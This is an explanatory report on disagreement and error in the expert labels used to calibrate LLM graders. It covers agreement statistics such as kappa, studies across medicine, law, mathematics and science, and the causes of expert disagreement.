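# Disagreement and Error in the Expert Labels Used to Calibrate AI Graders

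## What expert labels do for an automated grader

An automated grader is a system, usually a large language model, that judges whether an AI system's output is acceptable. Researchers also call it a verifier or a judge. Graders score the answers of competing models on benchmarks, and in training they supply the reward, the number that determines which of a model's attempts get reinforced. Some tasks don't need such a grader, because a short program can compare a multiple-choice answer with the key or run code against its tests. Proofs, medical advice and legal memos need a reader who knows the subject, because many different texts can be right and a wrong one often looks much like a right one.

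Experts can do that reading, but not in the quantities that AI development requires. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write Olympiad-level mathematical proofs. Each training batch held 1,024 proofs (16 attempts at each of 64 problems), and a grader scored every proof from 0 to 7 against a marking scheme. In medicine, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 patient consultations to Japanese practice and tested 18 models on them. Each model answered every consultation three times, and the consultations had 1,022 criteria in total, so the grader had to give about 55,000 verdicts. It could return 6,552 an hour on a single graphics processor. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) estimated that people needed 200 hours to label roughly 5,000 AI-written comments on students' programs. At that pace, the medical verdicts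 would take more than 2,000 hours.

Legal research raises the same difficulty with longer documents. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters trained for professional work. Practitioners wrote legal questions and, for each one, a rubric listing the points a good memo should cover. A grader checks the memo against the rubric one point at a time. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, required 32 processors solely for grading.

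An automated grader's verdicts can be wrong in ways that a glance at a few of them may not reveal. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example. A student compares two prompts for a model that writes feedback, one of which asks for plain writing. The grader looks sound on a quick read. It scores the plain version 0.08 points lower out of 25, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.15 to 0.98, which is effectively a tie. But this grader gives higher scores to longer texts, and plain writing is shorter, so the bias could hide a real improvement. To find out, the student has to compare the grader's scores with human ones.

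### One answer, from output to comparison

The Japanese benchmark includes a consultation about acute chest pain. One criterion, worth nine points, is met if the answer tells the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The grader marked 48 of the 54 answers that Hisada and colleagues collected as meeting it. The other six advised the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but left out the number.

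Suppose experts label one of those six answers. Under the study's procedure, two physicians who did not write the case each read the conversation and the answer, then independently decide whether the answer meets the criterion. If they disagree, the item goes to adjudication, where another expert or a discussion settles the disagreement. The outcome is the gold label, the expert verdict that developers treat as the right answer when they check a grader. The grader receives the same conversation, answer and criterion, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. If the physicians pass the answer because adults in Japan know the number, and the grader rejects it, developers count one wrongful rejection against the grader.

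A calibration set is a sample of outputs that each have a gold label and a verdict from the grader. The Japanese set has 997 such outputs. Calibrating a grader means using the set to choose or adjust the grader, or to estimate its error rates and correct its scores. Comparing the label with the verdict is informative only if neither influenced the other. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians assessed 159 answers without seeing one another's judgments or the grader's, and none of them had helped write the criteria.

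Two rates summarise the result. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable outputs that the grader passes. Specificity is the share of truly unacceptable outputs that it rejects. A single accuracy figure can hide a very poor value of one behind a good value of the other, as Jain and colleagues found when they had 14 models grade comments on faulty Python programs. Most of the graders passed more than 96% of the valid comments, yet they typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so the failure barely showed. A grader with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time. One that passed everything without reading it would be right 92.5% of the time. (The graders were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but the arithmetic applies to any set with few bad outputs.)

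### Three uses of a calibration set

Developers use gold labels to choose between graders, or between prompts for the same grader. Qu and colleagues tried five grading prompts on 438 human-graded solutions. They first subtracted the average score for each problem, because their training method compares attempts at the same problem and so isn't affected by a uniformly harsh grader. The average gap between human and automated scores then ranged from 1.57 points with the worst prompt to 1.21 with the best, which held the grader strictly to the marking scheme. The 438 solutions covered only 22 problems, which is a small sample for choosing a prompt. To compare grading models, the team then used a second set with reference scores from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, so any consistent mistake by Gemini would be treated as correct.

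A calibration set can also show that several graders are about equally good, so developers can choose among them on cost. Hisada and colleagues fixed their selection rule before they compared nine grader configurations. A grader qualified if its agreement with the gold labels was not clearly worse than the best grader's, within a set margin. Among those that qualified, they preferred a model they could run themselves, then the cheapest commercial one. Four configurations qualified. The commercial ones among them had nearly identical agreement with the gold labels, but their prices varied sevenfold, from $0.00084 to $0.00586 per verdict.

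Repeatedly tuning a grading prompt on the same labels can fit it to the quirks of that sample. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 outputs for tuning and held back another 108. The researchers revised the prompt using a DeepSeek model as the grader. DeepSeek's chance-corrected agreement with the human labels was 0.555 on the tuning sample but 0.350 on the held-back outputs. A Kimi model given the same job scored 0.712 and 0.711, and the researchers chose it. Some movement in such scores is noise. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) went through about 50 revisions of a grading prompt and found that the same prompt could shift by about 0.13 on a similar measure between runs.

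Setting a pass threshold is a separate decision. A grader that scores outputs from 0 to 7 needs a cut-off, and a panel of graders needs a rule for how many objections it takes to reject an output. A stricter threshold catches more bad outputs but also rejects more good ones. Jain and colleagues used human labels to find the balance for their 14 graders. The best rule rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 objected. Its specificity was 30.9%, against 19.2% for a simple majority, while sensitivity remained at 95.5%. The rule's estimates of how often each of six models wrote valid comments were off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority. The team picked four because it did best on those same six models, so the 2.8-point figure probably understates somewhat the error to expect on other models.

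The remaining use of expert labels is to correct the grader's reported scores without changing the grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. The grader passes 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, so the model's reported score is 60%. A model that is right 95% of the time gets a reported score of 87%. The grader therefore overstates the weaker model's accuracy, understates the stronger one's, and shrinks the gap between them from 45 points to 27. If developers know the grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can use a standard formula to recover the true share of correct answers from the reported score. They estimate these two rates from the calibration set.

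*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that developers can estimate the two rates once and reuse them for each new model, with no further human labelling, as long as the rates stay the same. That condition is hard to meet, because a new model may make mistakes of a kind that the grader misses more often, and the old labels would not show this.

### Raw agreement and kappa

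All three uses take the gold labels as correct. The usual way to test that assumption is to give the same outputs to two experts and see how often they concur. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to read, but two experts who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never look at the answers. Kappa, in full Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that the two raters' overall pass rates would produce by chance:

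kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts each grade 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. If each passes half of the answers, they would both pass the same answer 25% of the time by chance (0.5 × 0.5) and both reject it another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If each expert instead passes 90% of the answers, chance agreement rises to 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa drops to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

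| | Each expert passes 50 of 100 | Each expert passes 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 85 |
| Both reject | 45 | 5 |
| Experts split | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The difference comes from the rejections. When one expert rejects an answer, the other also rejects it in 45 of 50 cases in the left-hand column, but in only 5 of 10 in the right-hand column. The second pair of experts therefore offers much weaker guidance for a grader meant to catch bad answers, even though both pairs have the same raw agreement.

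Neither percent agreement nor kappa means much without the pass rate, as real figures show. The Japanese physicians agreed on only 75.6% of the 911 items that both had judged in identical wording, compared with 90% for the invented experts. But about 48% of the gold labels were "met", so chance agreement was close to one half and kappa was 0.51, higher than the 0.44 in the right-hand column.

Some medical evaluations report a different measure, macro-F1, for much the same reason. It averages the agreement scores for "met" and "not met", so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses it on the grounds that plain accuracy misleads when most criteria get the same verdict. In the worked example, macro-F1 is 0.90 for the even mix and 0.72 for the uneven one.

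Two statistics related to kappa also appear in this literature. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two raters and missing labels. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses it for experts who assess AI answers about the news. The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, and it reached 0.996 for the combined ratings of nine people in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026).

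Agreement between experts often serves as the standard for the grader, but the two scores can rest on different kinds of labels. All nine configurations that Hisada and colleagues tested agreed with the gold labels better than the two physicians agreed with each other, scoring between 0.795 and 0.851 on an F1 measure, against 0.756 for the physicians. This doesn't show that the graders judge better than physicians, because the graders were compared with labels already corrected by adjudication, while each physician was compared with one colleague's unreviewed verdicts. Measured against the same adjudicated labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, above every grader, but this comparison favors them because their own verdicts went into the labels. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses a fairer design, scoring each physician against a reference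 that comes from the other physicians.

### Errors and legitimate differences

When two experts disagree, one of them may have missed the correct answer. The question may also have no single correct answer, in which case a competent expert could defend either verdict.

An example memo in Chen and colleagues' paper raises both questions with right answers and questions of judgment. It concerns a defamation suit over a reference in which a New York employer called a former employee bad at the job and generally unpleasant. The memo states that pure opinion cannot ground a defamation claim under New York law, citing the state constitution and a 2024 decision. There is a right answer about whether those sources support the statement, and a lawyer who misreads the decision has made an error. How concise the memo should be depends on who will read it and how much they already know. Chen and colleagues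 left conciseness out of their overall score, partly because it is so subjective.

More careful checking can find and correct a wrong label, but it cannot settle a contested item, one on which qualified experts still differ after careful, independent review. Goldfarb and colleagues call such differences "reasonable pluralism" and distinguish them from disagreements caused by a vague standard, which a better definition might resolve. They refer contested items to a larger group and, if that group cannot agree, take a majority vote. The resulting gold label reflects which view had more supporters on that panel, and they acknowledge that another panel of equally qualified experts might have set different targets.

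A grader that departs from the majority loses a mark even on a contested item. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), a study of the physician-labelled benchmark from which the Japanese consultations came, objects to this. Once evaluators reduce several physicians' labels to one "correct" answer, they can no longer tell a model that got the case wrong from one that sided with the minority. Raw agreement and kappa do not help, because they count a split the same way whatever caused it. The correction methods do not solve the problem by themselves either, because Lee and colleagues assume that human disagreement is absent or already resolved.

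## How often experts agree when they grade AI answers

Experts often disagree when they grade the same AI answer. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases examined in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In other fields, agreement ranges from nearly unanimous to little better than chance. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the experts had to decide and which answers they graded.

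### Law, finance and business documents

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,100 questions in law and finance. The professional who wrote each question also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for judging an answer, and the instructions required each criterion to cover a single point on which most readers would agree. To choose an automated grader, the team had two experts decide whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the questions met each criterion. At the average number of criteria per question, this comes to roughly 3,500 pairs of verdicts. The experts' kappa was 0.589, somewhat above the Japanese physicians' 0.51, but they still disagreed a good deal even though the criteria were meant to be objective. Two of the three automated graders the team tried matched the experts slightly better than the experts matched each other (0.603 and 0.605), and the team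 picked the cheaper one.

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI instead asked experts for an overall preference. It collected work tasks from 44 occupations, and experts from the relevant occupation compared an AI-made document with one by a human professional, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Agreement between experts was 70.8% on the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, excluding 12 that its automated grader could not handle.

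The 70.8% agreement figure is an average that counts a tie and a win as half an agreement. Each expert's verdict scores 1 for preferring the AI's document, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for preferring the human's, and agreement is one minus the gap between the two scores. The share of identical verdicts could therefore be anywhere from 41.6%, if every disagreement involved a tie, to 70.8%, if none did. Two people who chose by coin toss would average 50% agreement. The figure covers all the occupations, including software development, and combines the models, although experts agreed more about the weaker ones, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

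Newer benchmarks of professional work report both much higher and much lower agreement. In *MKA* (2026), three people checked AI-made documents for 50 tasks against pass/fail criteria, and pairs of raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. The criteria seem to have left little to judgment, because some of the automated grader's wrongful rejections came from matching wording too literally when experts accepted an equivalent.

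*BankerToolBench* (2026) posed a more open question by having 21 investment bankers rate how ready documents by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 were for use. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as acceptable. A second banker was 3.68 times as likely to accept a document that the first had accepted as one that the first had rejected. But when one of the two gave one of the better ratings, they agreed "well below 50%" of the time. These results are compatible. For example, if second bankers accepted 10% of the documents that the first banker rejected, they would accept about 37% of those that the first accepted.

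Experts can disagree completely when they don't share a marking scheme. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) includes a validation study in which three annotators trained in grading business-school cases each wrote their own rubric. Their scores on one case ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Mathematics

Research mathematicians write the problems for *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) and normally grade the AI-written proofs for their own problems. To check how reliable this grading is, several mathematicians independently graded answers to 43 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of assessments. They scored each proof from 0 to 3 for overall progress and gave it eight yes-or-no marks, such as whether the end result was correct and whether the proof contained a particular kind of error.

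Two mathematicians agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. Their progress scores were identical in 56.2% of cases and within one point in 89.6%. Some of the disagreement arose because a second rater sometimes failed a proof for citing a real, applicable result that the rater didn't know. Schmitt and colleagues expect a problem's own author to make this mistake less often, so the figures may understate how reliable the benchmark's actual grades are.

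In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), a graph theory benchmark, three evaluators with experience of marking graduate mathematics graded proofs by five models. The evaluators worked independently, with a reference solution and without seeing the models' names. Each model attempted 11 problems twice, first with a plain prompt and then with an instruction to reason step by step, which gave 55 proofs per prompt. The evaluators scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and then each converted their own scores to pass or fail.

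| Pair of evaluators | Kappa, plain prompt | Kappa, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Second and third | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The sample is too small to show which evaluators agree most, or whether step-by-step proofs are harder to judge. The evaluators passed about a quarter of the proofs written under the plain prompt. At that rate, a kappa of 0.60 from 55 proofs has a margin of error of roughly ±0.25, and the real margin is wider because the proofs cover only 11 problems.

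### Science and psychology

Scientists' judgments of peer reviews provide a larger sample. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to assess individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and AI models wrote the rest. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently assessed the same criticisms, 908 in all. The two scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. When both thought it was correct, they agreed 59.9% of the time on its significance, which they rated on a three-level scale.

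The 85.8% agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the scientists considered most criticisms correct, so they would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.28. Kim and colleagues' counts imply that both scientists accepted 743 of the criticisms, both rejected 36, and they split on 129. When one scientist judged a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time.

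The lowest figures come from psychology. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, studied messages that people had written to therapists. A cognitive distortion is a habit of biased thinking, such as concluding from one failed interview that one will never find a job. They had GPT-4 label the distortions in each message, then picked 101 messages where its labels differed from existing human labels. Three psychology experts saw both sets of labels in random order, without knowing which set came from GPT-4. Each expert could endorse either set fully or partly, endorse both, or reject both.

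Two of the experts had a kappa of 0.44 with each other, but the third had kappas of only 0.16 and 0.11 with them. The third expert also rejected both sets of labels for 45% of the messages, compared with 5% and 9% for the other two. The experts showed no clear preference between the human labels and GPT-4's. Many of the messages described events and feelings but not the thoughts behind them, so a therapist would normally ask more questions before naming a distortion.

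### Two baselines from before AI grading

Medical experts also disagree outside AI evaluation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites pathologists' interpretations of breast biopsies, which reached 75.3% concordance overall but 48% on atypia, the borderline category of abnormal cells that are not cancer.

Experts also often disagree in peer review. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent roughly 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. According to Kim and colleagues, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021).

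The conference result could reflect about as much raw agreement as the pathologists' 75.3%, though it sounds far worse. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and half of those acceptances overlap. Both committees then accept 12.5% of the papers and both reject 62.5%. For these same decisions, raw agreement is 75% and kappa is 0.33.

| Field | Source | Experts | What they judged | Agreement |
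|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and finance | Akyürek and colleagues | 2 | Answers to 101 questions; each criterion met or not met | Kappa 0.589 |
| 44 occupations | Patwardhan and colleagues | 3 per document, blinded | 220 tasks; AI or human document preferred | 70.8%, with half credit for ties |
| Professional documents | *MKA* | 3 | 50 tasks; each criterion passed or failed | 99.8% |
| Investment banking | *BankerToolBench* | 21 in all | 172 ratings of readiness for use | Under 50% when one rating was favourable |
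| Research mathematics | Schmitt and colleagues | Several, independent | 43 questions, 144 pairs of assessments; yes-or-no marks | 93.7% on end result, 66.7% on incorrect logic |
| Graph theory | Nader and colleagues | 3, independent | 110 proofs of 11 problems; pass or fail | Kappa 0.48 to 0.83 |
| Science | Kim and colleagues | 2 per paper, independent | 908 criticisms of papers | 85.8% on correctness, 59.9% on significance |
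| Psychology | Sharma and colleagues | 3 | 101 messages with disputed labels; six options | Kappa 0.11 to 0.44 |

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Ranking these fields by raw agreement instead of kappa could change their order. The lawyers and finance experts had a kappa of 0.589, twice that of the scientists who judged whether criticisms were correct. But the raw agreement this implies depends on how often they marked criteria as met. If they marked half as met, it was about 79%, lower than the scientists' 85.8%. If they marked 80% as met, it was about 87%, slightly higher.

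Agreement also depends on the length of the scale. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) compared two independent sets of expert marks for 65 student-written solutions. On a scale from 0 to 5, the marks were identical for 32.3% of the solutions and within one point for 72.3%. The research mathematicians agreed more often, at 56.2% and 89.6%, but they had only four scores to choose from. Two people picking scores at random would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time on the four-point scale and 44.4% of the time on the six-point one. Chance doesn't explain the whole gap, but the solutions also differed in difficulty and authorship.

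Researchers can raise or lower agreement by choosing which items to include. The same pathologists would have had 48% concordance on a set containing only atypia. Sharma and colleagues' sample is also selective, since it leaves out every message that GPT-4 and the earlier annotators labeled the same way. Agreement would probably have been higher on a random sample, but perhaps still not high, because the original annotators had matched each other only 33.7% of the time on about a third of the full collection.

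The preparation experts get before labelling also varies. The graph theory evaluators had a reference solution, while the business-school annotators had to devise their own marking schemes. Some teams train their raters to apply the same standards, which can raise agreement, but only to a limited extent. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management skills. Their kappa was still between 0.45 and 0.64 after several rounds of this training.

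Akyürek and colleagues also report 93.9% agreement for the same benchmark, but that figure measures how often an independent expert considered the criteria valid. Experts can agree that a criterion is valid and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

How much agreement is enough depends on how the labels are used. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) compared an AI system with human audiologists on simulated cases. A single rater's overall score was moderately reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.57, but all four raters scored the AI higher on average. Disagreement over individual cases can average out in a comparison of two systems. It is a bigger problem when developers check a grader case by case, because they then mark the grader right or wrong against each doubtful label.

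### Outcomes and flaws

Comparisons within one study avoid many of these problems because the same experts judge the same items under the same instructions. In these comparisons, experts seem to agree more often on whether the final result is right than on what kind of flaw an answer contains or how serious the flaw is.

The mathematicians in Schmitt and colleagues' study are the clearest case. Their agreement was below 75% on all four types of error: invented facts (74.4%), conceptual errors (74.0%), calculation errors (70.4%) and incorrect logic (66.7%). Some of the disagreement may arise because the categories overlap. If a proof applies a theorem where its conditions don't hold, one mathematician may call that a conceptual error and another incorrect logic, even though both have found the same faulty step.

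Base rates are unlikely to explain the gap. If two raters tick "incorrect logic" equally often, 66.7% agreement corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.33. The 93.7% agreement on end results would give a kappa that low only if each rater gave the same verdict to about 95% of the proofs. That would be surprising, since the three best models each solved between 32% and 49% of the benchmark's problems completely.

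Kim and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Raw agreement fell from 85.8% on whether a criticism was correct to 59.9% on how significant it was, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose slightly from 0.28 to 0.31. The significance rating had three levels and a more even spread of answers, so the scientists would have agreed on it less often by chance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected statistic, which stays high when nearly all items receive the same verdict. AC1 fell from 0.82 to 0.44. Their study therefore supports the pattern only if one accepts AC1's way of accounting for chance.

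Experts also disagree about the severity of mistakes in marking that does not involve AI. Gohr and colleagues point to an earlier study in which four mathematics professors graded six proofs. Their marks varied more because they disagreed about how serious a mistake was than because one of them had misjudged a proof outright. Six proofs are too few for a reliable estimate, but the explanation fits Gohr and colleagues' own data, in which two experts' marks differed by 1.08 points on average.

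The pattern does not extend to every overall verdict. The bankers often disagreed about whether a document was ready to use, even though that is a judgment about an outcome. Raters can check the end result of a mathematics problem against a known answer, but readiness for use combines many small judgments about errors, presentation and what a client would tolerate. Disagreements about severity therefore affect the overall rating too.

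A developer building a calibration set can therefore rely on some labels more than others. A second expert is likely to agree with a label for a checkable result. A label that takes two points off for a "major" gap in the reasoning depends more on who graded the answer, and an AI grader that takes off only one point may be no further from expert opinion than a second mathematician would be.

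## Why experts disagree

Two experts may disagree about an answer because one is stricter, understands the criterion differently or overlooks a mistake. They may also hold different professional views, or make different assumptions when the question leaves out facts about the patient or client. Even the same expert might give the opposite verdict a week later. Anyone building a calibration set needs to know which of these caused a disagreement, because clarifying the criterion won't prevent errors that come from skimming the answer.

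### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, separates three sources of variation using the example of two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. If one judge's sentences are longer on average, the difference is level noise. The judges would also rank the ten cases differently, since the stricter one may go easy on some offences and the more lenient one may be hard on repeat offenders. These reactions to particular cases are pattern noise. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who might sentence the same defendant differently when tired or rushed.

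A physician who passes fewer answers than colleagues do adds level noise to a set of gold labels. One who is strict only about medication adds pattern noise, and one who misses a dosing error late in the day adds occasion noise. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) treats occasion noise as a subtype of pattern noise and calls the lasting part stable pattern noise. Under either scheme, only having the same expert grade the same answer again can separate the lasting part from occasion noise, so if two experts each grade an answer once and disagree, nobody knows whether they would disagree again.

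These terms describe where the variation comes from, but they don't establish that anyone is wrong. A specialist who always misses a certain error and one with a defensible minority view both produce pattern noise.

### The HealthBench decomposition

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* applies this scheme to OpenAI's medical benchmark. The data are 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, an AI response and one of 34 criteria, and the physician marks the criterion as met or not met. The researchers coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then modelled each verdict as a sum:

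verdict = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

The physician effect is how far a physician's marks tend to lie above or below the average. The criterion effect is the same measure for a criterion, and the residual is what remains. The model estimates how much each part varies from verdict to verdict.

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
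| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician share, which corresponds to level noise, is small. A variance of 0.0043 means a physician's pass rate typically lies about 6.6 percentage points above or below the average, after adjusting for the criteria. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Dropping the harshest and most lenient graders would therefore do little to reduce disagreement in labels like these.

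The criterion share measures differences in how often answers meet each criterion, not disagreement between physicians. When the researchers modelled whether physicians disagreed on a case, the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the measure.

The paper attributes the whole residual to pattern and occasion noise, which overstates their share. The model has no term for the individual case, so the residual also includes differences in quality that both physicians recognised. Pairs of physicians split about 22% of the time. Two verdicts that split have a variance of 0.5 and two that match have a variance of 0, so disagreement contributes about 0.11 to the total variance of 0.18, or 61%. By this rough calculation, at least 20 of the residual's 81.8 percentage points come from differences between answers on which the physicians agreed. Pattern and occasion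 noise are still by far the largest component.

### Missing information

Medical specialty and topic labels did little to identify the cases on which physicians split. Criteria whose wording calls for a value judgment drew somewhat more disagreement, but wording and length together explained only about 1.2% of the variation. Given one split case and one unanimous case, a model using such surface features would pick out the split one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

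Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. Physicians had separately labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, so the researchers could compare disagreement across 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

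A second set of labels supports the same conclusion. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases in which the conversation gave too little context and 25.8% of those in which it gave enough.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, interviewed three psychiatrists who had rated AI responses to short messages about mental health. One said that raters can disagree because they have to imagine who will receive the response and may imagine different people. The same reassurance could help one of those people and harm the other.

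Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to disagreement among the HealthBench physicians, who had to judge whether an answer met a criterion rather than choose a treatment. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer acknowledges the mixed evidence.

The paper notes that the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but their practical effect could be larger than that figure suggests. If adding the missing facts brought disagreement in the third group down to 13.2%, the number of split cases across all three groups would fall by about 31%. Nobody has tested whether adding those facts would have this effect. The researchers compared existing conversations, and those that lack context may also have harder criteria. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, in the group of cases about seeking context.

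Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Physicians split more often on borderline answers, but this is partly a result of the method, because the researchers measured an answer's quality by the same physicians' pass rates. Exactly two physicians rated 94.1% of cases, so a typical disagreement is one against one, with no majority to suggest who erred. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement is occasion noise, the variation in one physician's judgments of the same case at different times.

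### The same expert on another day

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites a pathology study as a clue to why experts disagree. In it, 49 pathologists each interpreted 60 breast biopsies, then interpreted them again at least nine months later. They repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. Agreement between pathologists was not much lower than each pathologist's agreement with their own earlier reading.

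| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Two pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer confined to a milk duct) | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign, without atypia | 84% | 77% |

If all pathologists shared the same standards and varied only from one occasion to the next, they would disagree with their colleagues as often as with their own earlier readings, and the two columns would match. Lasting differences between pathologists therefore account for only the gaps of 3 to 10 percentage points between the columns. For atypia, pathologists disagreed with their own earlier reading 47% of the time and with a colleague's 57% of the time, so most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone applied one standard.

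Surgeons' judgments are similarly unstable. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey that asked surgeons about the same situations at different times. In 12 of 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the responses reversed.

Clear thresholds seem to make experts more consistent. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course where pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells carrying the protein PD-L1 reached a fixed cut-off. On a second reading, they gave the same verdict 95.9% of the time with a cut-off of 1% and 91.4% with a cut-off of 50%. However, the second reading took place on the second day, so some pathologists may have remembered their first verdicts.

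Repeat judgments of AI outputs are scarce. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored AI-generated business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and technical validity. About three months later, experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. All three percentages are multiples of 12.5, so the sample could be as small as eight scores. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians regrade AI and human answers to patients' questions, but each physician regraded only six answers, too few to support a conclusion.

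The HealthBench paper suggests that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of its residual. The share could be higher if medical grading resembled biopsy reading, but a physician checking one narrow criterion may be more consistent than a pathologist choosing between diagnoses. Developers could measure occasion noise in their own labels by giving each expert a few dozen answers a second time without telling them.

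An expert's verdicts may also depend on what the expert believes about the answer's source. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), clinicians assessed a GPT-4 model's answers to 319 difficult medical questions. Before the last 170, the researchers told them that the model did badly on this set. One clinician, who worked through all the questions, agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before the warning and 57.6% after it. Other clinicians, who divided the same questions among themselves, showed no such change. The questions before and after the warning were also different, so the evidence is weak.

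### Overlooked errors

Some disagreements arise simply because one expert misses an error. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a university course that required proofs. A graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant each independently graded 30 students' work on a five-part problem, using the same rubric. They agreed on the quality of the solution in 130 of 150 cases (86.67%), and many of the 20 disagreements arose because one assistant had missed an error.

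Overlooked errors were the main cause of disagreement between the teaching assistants, so a second look at the proof would settle many of these cases. When the assistants disagreed with an AI grader, the grader had often found the same mistake but judged it more severely, or had rejected skipped steps that the course allowed. Settling those disputes requires a decision about how severely to penalize a mistake. The study covers a single problem, and teaching assistants are not research mathematicians, but overlooked errors were also the main cause of disagreement in the Open Proof Corpus, a larger collection of AI-written proofs with human grades.

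### Different professional standards

Jafari and colleagues make the strongest case that experts disagree because their professional views really differ. Their three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The rubric described every score, and the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples. Agreement was still poor, with intraclass correlations between 0.087 and 0.295 for a single rater. This statistic can be low partly because the responses are similar in quality. A typical rating was about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average.

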